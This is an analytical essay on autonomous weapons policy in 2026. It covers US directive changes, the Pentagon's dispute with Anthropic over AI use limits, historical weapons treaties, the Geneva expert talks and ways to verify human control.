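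President Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026. He accused competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that.

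The memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI, and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Taken literally, this would rule out a drone that flies without a radio link, since nobody could correct it after launch. An administration could therefore use the memorandum to tighten the directive. Congressional Democrats worried that the new version would loosen the rules instead, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. Gallego asked how it would prevent friendly fire and whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks.

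Specialists disagreed about what the update should change. In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande argue that the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets by itself, even if it only commands other weapons. This would bring more systems under review. They also want American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises at once, because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Tan argues for a more limited update of the existing definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

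The CSIS paper also shows how easily people can overestimate the advantage of automating. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest. Later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from every engagement. They also compare the first country to build the software for autonomous warfare with the first to build a nuclear weapon, which they say kept its advantage for a generation. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

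The new directive was due on 3 September. The Pentagon had not issued it by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, and no news of it had appeared by early December. The Pentagon could have withheld a new version from the public, as it did with the targeting doctrine, although the law requires it to tell Congress within 30 days of any change. As far as the public knows, the 2023 rules still apply.

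Congress may now write its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some for AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees in January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes, so the Pentagon can expect more questions about the update.

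These documents show that American officials cite rivalry as a reason for loosening rules, but the documents don't prove that rivalry is the main cause. The Trump administration has also cut rules in areas where no foreign army is involved. The Joint Staff attributes the new targeting doctrine to several years of work that drew on exercises and war games. Officials who want fewer restrictions also have a reason to mention China or Russia, whatever their real motives.

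### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov, the legal review of such a weapon should now generally take no more than 10 days, and a service may not repeat another service's safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim approval while they finish the paperwork.

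The 10 days start only when the reviewers have the information they need, and testing can take place before then, so they are less drastic than they sound. The memo also leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged and does not allow anyone to break the law or compromise public safety, according to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

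The incentives in Hegseth's counter-drone guidance may matter more than its 30-day deadline. Officials must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force when they deny a request, but not when they approve one. If an office does not answer within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a corrected version of 5 November, told officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and criticised "self-imposed restrictions". The correction mostly changed which lawyers handle the reviews.

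Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, since a drone can kill soldiers while their defences await approval. Unexplained drones have also been flying over American bases. Faster approval is easier to justify for counter-drone weapons than for weapons that attack people, because most counter-drone weapons attack machines. But a reviewer needs to weigh delay against the risk of approving a dangerous system, and will find it easier to refuse if approving one also puts their name on record.

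### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has also tried to remove limits set by its suppliers. Anthropic, an American AI company, provides its Claude models on the Pentagon's classified networks. During the war with Iran, American forces used Claude within Maven to assess intelligence and plan strikes, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Anthropic accepted much military use but refused to license its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

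On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wouldn't drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement on 26 February that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and that the company had offered to help make them more reliable. In terms of the game, he thought the harm from accidents was still too great.

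The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should decide on such weapons than about the weapons themselves.

On 27 February the Pentagon rejected the company's limits. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) described the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

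Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that the government had likely punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. The judges gave less weight to the financial harm to one company than to the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Companies normally take this step after losing before a smaller panel. The March and April rulings concerned free speech and procurement powers, and did not settle whether AI is reliable enough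 to choose targets.

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to the wording OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. But the limit goes no further than those rules, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack.

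The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which troops depend. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

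There is a good argument for requiring suppliers to accept any lawful use. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company, and a commander should not discover in the middle of a battle that a supplier has switched off his planning software. The argument is weaker against limits that a company states before it signs a contract, because the Pentagon can then buy from someone else. If every supplier has to accept any lawful use, the Pentagon's own rules, which it is now rewriting, become the main restraint beyond the law.

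### Policies in five other countries

Several governments reject fully autonomous weapons in terms that rule out very little. China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using them, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that keep learning by themselves. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that definition. China has meanwhile displayed armed robot dogs in an exercise with Cambodia and is developing drone swarms. It has not made public how much human approval its forces require in practice.

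Britain's 2017 doctrine set a similarly high bar, counting a machine as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no existing weapon could do. Its 2022 policy is more useful because it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the British and American wordings as different policies based on the same law. Allied forces therefore face a practical problem if they share a target list but disagree about how much checking it needs.

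Russia wants each state to decide what form human control takes, and opposes binding international measures. The V2U drone and the strike on Zaporizhzhia suggest that in practice Russia accepts little human control after launch. Israel also opposes new binding rules, and its companies sell Harpy to other armies. Accounts differ on how carefully Israeli officers have checked targets in Gaza.

The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one the next year, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, American diplomats objected that the resolution might lead to global governance of the technology. In September 2026, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition was putting the Geneva text in doubt.

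Ukraine has the strongest reasons to loosen its rules, because it is fighting a larger army under heavy jamming. In June 2026 it still required a person to confirm each target, despite its reported tests in Crimea. If Ukraine can keep this rule during the war, countries at peace will find it harder to claim that they must loosen theirs. But the rule may not last if the tests go well.

Reports of autonomous attacks can also make other countries less patient. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) treats the disputed test near Chasiv Yar as an established case of a swarm killing at least two soldiers, and concludes that states urgently need new rules. A general who believes the same story may conclude instead that his own army is falling behind.

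### Why commanders may hold back

Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. A weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill their soldiers, reveal their plans or start a fight they didn't want. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search an area of sea for an enemy ship by itself. Scharre recounts that the Navy never fired it in combat. Its range was so long that the target could sail away while the missile was in flight, and officers feared it would find a merchant ship instead. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s.

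The Tomahawk case also supports the game. The Soviet fleet was by then no longer much of a threat, so the missile offered less of an advantage, while the possible accidents were as bad as before. When China's navy grew, the United States developed a new long-range anti-ship missile that can find its way around defences and recognise its target, though people still choose which ship to attack.

American officials say nothing fundamental has changed. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision, and its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision" while building a network of AI agents to assist commanders. There is no public evidence that the United States has used a weapon that selects and attacks people without approval. The Pentagon has not published a weaker version of its directive, although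 the president ordered a new version.

But commanders' distrust mainly protects their own side. An officer may come to trust a drone that reliably finds trucks and never attacks his troops, even if it sometimes hits a tractor. Distrust can also fade when the alternative gets worse, so if jamming stops nine out of ten piloted drones, he may prefer an unpredictable one that gets through. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Officers will find it harder to ask for more time to test a weapon if their superiors think the process is already too slow.

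## Treaties on new weapons and the Geneva talks

A treaty is harder to abandon than a defence ministry's own rules, because a state that leaves a treaty has to give notice and explain itself to its allies. This is one reason governments that fear a race in autonomous weapons want a treaty. States have made treaties on new weapons for more than a century, and some worked much better than others.

### Sea mines and submarines

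The 1907 Hague convention on contact mines, which followed the Russo-Japanese War, limited how long a weapon that nobody aims could stay dangerous. A drifting mine had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it, and an anchored mine as soon as it broke loose. Designers could meet the rule cheaply, for instance with a valve that let in water. Navies also had a selfish reason to comply, because a drifting mine can sink the ship that laid it.

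The convention's other rules were weaker. States could not mine an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, but a navy could get around this by claiming that it was also targeting warships. The convention applied only if every country in a war had joined. Russia never signed, so the rules did not formally bind anyone in the First World War, in which navies laid more than 200,000 mines. The convention also mentions only contact mines, and by 1939 Germany was laying magnetic mines, which explode without contact.

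The rules still had some force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice drew on them when it found that the United States had broken the law by laying mines off Nicaragua without warning shipping. In 2022 loose mines drifted across the Black Sea to Turkey and Romania. Observers could see that the mines were adrift and still dangerous but not who had laid them, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

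The 1936 London protocol on submarines was stricter. A submarine had to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it if the ship had stopped when ordered, and lifeboats on the open sea did not count as safe. Nearly 50 states accepted this, including Germany. Yet on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning, killing more than 110 people. Germany gradually loosened its orders to submarines over the following months. On 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

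The protocol was clear and breaches were hard to hide, but it failed because it required submarines to give up surprise, their main advantage. A submarine that surfaced to stop a ship could be rammed or shelled, and it had no room to take the ship's crew aboard. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made stopping a ship even more dangerous. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way.

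### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the Geneva talks take place, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had hardly begun to field them, though a Chinese company was already advertising one. The United States cancelled a similar project the month the ban was adopted. Because the protocol bans only weapons "specifically designed" to blind, armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle sensors, even if these sometimes injure an eye.

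The protocol has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale. Armies lost little by giving them up, since a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. The ICRC had also publicized how horrifying the injury was. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons like this precedent best because states acted before the weapon had spread.

In May 1996 the parties to the same convention failed to agree on a landmine ban and settled for tighter rules, including the self-destruction rule described earlier. That October Canada invited any willing government to return to Ottawa and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 states did so in December 1997. The treaty forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer these mines, and they have since destroyed more than 55 million of them. Recorded casualties from mines and other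 explosive remnants of war fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, although the end of several wars also helped. Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and by February 2026 all five were out. They argued that the threat from Russia had changed the military value of mines. Ukraine could not leave during the war, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

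### What the lasting limits had in common

| Limit | Military value of what it forbids | Line | Breaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting mines, 1907 | Low, since they endanger the user | Clear, one hour | Visible, but often hard to attribute | Outlasted both world wars, with breaches |
| Submarine attacks without warning, 1936 | High | Clear | Visible | Collapsed in months |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Fairly clear, but depends on the designer's purpose | Visible in the victims' injuries | No known large-scale use |
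| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate, and higher beside a hostile army | Very clear | Visible, since mines stay in the ground | Mostly kept, then five withdrawals |

Reciprocity matters most when a weapon is useful. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the battlefields of Europe, largely because each expected the other to retaliate with gas. The landmine ban held for nearly three decades without reciprocity because most of its members did not expect to need mines, and the members that left were those facing an army that had never given up mines.

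Military value seems to explain more than clarity does, though four cases cannot prove much, and it is easy to call a weapon useless after armies have given it up. Scharre looked at a much longer list of bans in *Army of None* and reached a similar view. He thought a ban's success depended mainly on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it seems, and how many countries have to cooperate.

A ban on all autonomous weapons would do badly by these standards. The weapons are valuable because they can keep working when their communications are jammed, states disagree about what to prohibit, and a breach can go undetected. Narrower limits have better prospects. A ban on machines that target people would be easier to define, and a cap on running time resembles the 1907 rule that unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving their operator's control.

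### The December 2025 draft

The states in the convention first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they told their expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). This wording let the experts draft a treaty-like text without acknowledging that it might become a treaty. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Varella reports that the number passed 70 in March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call.

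The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS has two tiers, prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest. The prohibitions cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law, as well as any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Much of this repeats existing law, since it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

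Other parts of the draft went further and barred states from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply. States could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy those weapons afterwards. The draft also called for human judgement and control, with the measures on area, time, targets and testing described earlier. It required states to investigate incidents that might have broken the law and stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

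One clause of the draft restricted autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC cites this clause as an earlier version of the limit it wants, which would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature. The clause is looser, because a house where soldiers are sleeping could also count as a military object.

### What the September 2026 report kept and cut

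The clause on military objects had been removed by the summer. On 3 September, with two days left, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal. Armenia had wanted the text to address the risk that buyers pass such weapons on.

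Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum needed to move forward and warned against further cuts. The biggest cuts came later. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair's notes on the 3 September draft suggest that it still contained the last four terms, with added explanations. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, complained of dilution "in the last hours".

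Limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission seem to have been removed just as late. Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record how it interpreted such a clause. The following week, according to the United Nations, France said the report left out these limits, reviews of modified weapons and details of testing. The United States also said the review of modified weapons needed more time.

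The experts officially adopted the report on 4 September, although it was already the early hours of the 5th. The chair had proposed that they "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom for finishing late without missing a deadline.

The report still contains a characterisation of autonomous weapons, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a requirement of "control and human judgment", and provisions on legal reviews and accountability. The characterisation resembles the December one, with some new wording. It describes a weapon and other components "operating together", which as a whole must be capable of attacking "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair interprets this as covering a system with that capability even when an army uses it only against objects.

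In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari examines the new phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" to describe the combination, which left out equipment that a weapon does not need to work. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The new phrase is looser. In a network where any of several sensors might find a target and any of several launchers might attack it, the autonomous weapon could consist of different machines from one hour to the next. The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and notes that states might now have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

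Two of the cuts are short but important. The final report leaves out design and development, so it applies only once somebody uses a weapon, after engineers have decided whether the weapon has an off switch. The report also refers only to humanitarian law, while the draft referred to international law in general. Humanitarian law covers armed conflict, but police also use drones, and human rights law allows them to kill only when absolutely necessary.

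### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "develop", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

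They finished shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, a compilation of agency reports. The dispute also kept the conference from reviewing how well states follow the convention's existing rules, including those on mines and incendiary weapons.

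The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, for instance as a new protocol to the convention. The old mandate required only "elements". The Swiss foreign ministry called the change a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). But the hardest question, whether the instrument should be binding, is still open, and because the parties decide by consensus, a single objection in 2028 would block a binding protocol.

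Published counts of the states that want a treaty range from 70 to 163 because they measure different kinds of support. In September, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, said they were ready to negotiate based on the Geneva text. About 100 spoke in favour of binding rules around the time of the November conference. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that have supported a binding instrument at some point, and 163 voted for a General Assembly resolution in the autumn. Voting for a resolution is much easier for a government than negotiating a treaty against an ally's wishes.

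### The arguments for a treaty

Austria told the September preparatory meeting that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. For example, two armies may both accept the duty to take precautions, but one may let a drone search for an hour and the other for a week. A treaty could set one limit for both. Supporters of a treaty also want to act before the weapons spread further. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

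The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and to restrict the rest. The organisation finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because civilians, the wounded and those who are surrendering are difficult to recognise. It also expects that police forces would adopt such weapons once armies had them.

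Its proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, and it draws a fairly clear line. A weapon that targets tanks would be legal even though tanks have people inside, just as the 1997 treaty allows mines meant for vehicles, but a robot that fires at anyone who walks down a road would be illegal.

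The ICRC would limit the weapons to targets that are military by nature, because the status of other targets can change. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target while they are on board, but may be full of civilians again when the weapon finds it, whereas a tank remains a military object.

The ban on targeting people has the same weakness as the landmine ban. It would probably hold best among countries that do not expect to be invaded. An army short of infantry, like Ukraine's, would find a robot that can guard a trench alone very useful, and the five states that left the landmine treaty did so because they wanted to be able to stop foot soldiers.

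### The view that existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions because humanitarian law already applies in full. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and wants further talks to clarify how existing law applies and which practical measures help states follow it. Turkey went furthest, saying that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument. India worries that a treaty might stigmatise the technology and hold back legitimate research.

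The best argument on this side is that general rules still apply when weapons change. The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers drones as well as catapults, whereas the 1907 convention did not cover magnetic mines. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by today's cameras and chips might be out of date before enough states had ratified it. It would also restrain only the armies that obey it, which is how the countries next to Russia came to see the landmine ban.

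States already had general rules in 1995 and 1997, but they still chose to ban particular weapons. Each army judges for itself, usually in secret, whether it complies with a general rule, whereas a specific rule gives designers and junior officers instructions they can follow. The ICRC said in March that the Geneva text should do more than restate existing rules, by clarifying how they apply to autonomous weapons and adding measures for the problems these weapons raise. The United States partly accepts the need for clarification, so the dispute with Washington is mostly about whether the result should be binding, and the one with Moscow is mostly about whether there should be new rules at all.

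### Checking a software setting

Arms-control inspectors usually count or measure things. Under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, they could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. But an armed drone looks the same whether or not it requires a person's approval to fire. Even if an inspector reads the software and finds that it requires approval, the army can load another version after she leaves.

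Governments are also unlikely to let her read the code, because an enemy could learn from it which objects the drone recognises and how to fool it. According to the United Nations, Turkey stated for the record in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

States may cheat secretly even after signing a treaty. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but few states have wanted to break it. Verification matters most for weapons that armies badly want, but armies are also most eager to hide how those weapons work.

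Mark Gubrud, a physicist, and Jürgen Altmann, a specialist in arms control, proposed a way to check for human control despite the secrecy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the army would store a record of what the operator saw and ordered. A program would compute a short code, called a hash, from that record, and the army would send only the hash to an international body. The hash reveals nothing about the attack, but changing a single character in the record would produce a different hash. If someone later accused the army of an autonomous attack, it could show the record to investigators, who would compute the hash again and compare the two. A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the first hash was computed.

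The same method could work for a weapon that flies without a radio link. Before launch, the army would register a hash of the search area, time limit and target profile. But the army could register nothing and deny that the attack was its own, or prepare a false record in advance. Even a genuine record that an officer pressed a button would not show whether she had time to think, so the method would help an honest government clear itself more than it would help investigators catch a dishonest one.

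Wreckage is harder to control, as the Russian drones in Ukraine show. Suppose that 5 per cent of an army's drones carry forbidden software, and that investigators recover 20 at random whose computers they can read. The chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

or 64 per cent. With 60 drones it is 95 per cent. These are good odds, but only during a war, and only if the computers survive the explosion and the army has not encrypted them. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had an unencrypted computer, a mistake that any army can correct.

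A treaty that regulated hardware could make wreckage more useful to investigators. It might require every armed drone to carry a receiver for a stop command, or a recorder that survives a crash. Investigators could then treat a missing part as a breach without reading any code. A working receiver would not prove that anyone was monitoring it, and jamming could still block the stop command, but an army would at least have to build a different machine to cheat.

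The United States and India have suggested a milder measure, in which states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges can correct exaggerated fears about a rival, which in the two-state game lead both sides to automate needlessly, but they cannot show what software a drone is running. For now, outsiders could most easily check rules whose violations leave physical traces, such as a ban on weapons that target people. Investigators could tell from the bodies that a weapon had killed people on foot far from any vehicle, but they would still have to establish that no operator had chosen those people as targets.

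### The General Assembly

Every member state can vote on disarmament in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, and none has a veto. The committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023, with 164, 161, 156 and, in 2026, 163 votes in favour. Support has hardly changed, but the resolutions have called for more. The 2023 text requested a report from the secretary-general, which WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, where Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. The latest resolution calls on states to negotiate an instrument, the ICRC reports. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against that of 2025.

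These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also adopt treaties. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same if the Geneva group produces a good text in 2028 and a few countries block it. However, the group's governments write by consensus, which may weaken the text long before then.

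The Assembly can also start negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Countries voted 122 to 1 to adopt that treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

### A treaty without consensus

The convention provides a way around the deadlock. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and the secretary-general then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, he must convene a conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 have already said they are ready to negotiate. Panama raised this option in September.

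But some of the 70 may have been willing to negotiate only if the major powers took part. Article 8 also says that new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as" the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would surely argue that the conference must work by consensus too.

A group of states could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Canada's group did with landmines. Norway followed that example in 2006 with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the parties in Geneva had again failed to agree. Ninety-four states signed a ban in December 2008. The United States, Russia and Ukraine did not join, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in their war. The ban still had some effect on countries outside it, since the last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016. But in 2023 the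 United States sent Ukraine large numbers from its stocks.

A treaty on autonomous weapons, similar to the landmine ban, could stop its members from selling such weapons and set a clear standard by which campaigners could judge other armies. It would have less influence than the landmine ban did on countries that don't join. Photographs of children who had lost legs to mines made it embarrassing for any government to defend those weapons, but a family whose house was hit by a drone may never learn whether a person chose the target.

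Some supporters of a treaty also dislike the idea of moving the talks out of the convention. South Africa, which wants a clear mandate to negotiate, warned against it in September. South Korea and India also warned against splitting the work between forums. Their concern is reasonable, because Russia and the United States take part in the Geneva talks and would probably stay away from a conference they could not block. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, but Ukraine is unlikely to want to be bound by rules that Russia had refused.

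If states wait until 2028, armies will also have bought many more of these weapons and will be less willing to give them up. The landmine ban took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing ceremony, and the cluster-munitions ban about two years. A group of willing states could therefore probably write its own treaty in the time the Geneva experts have just received.
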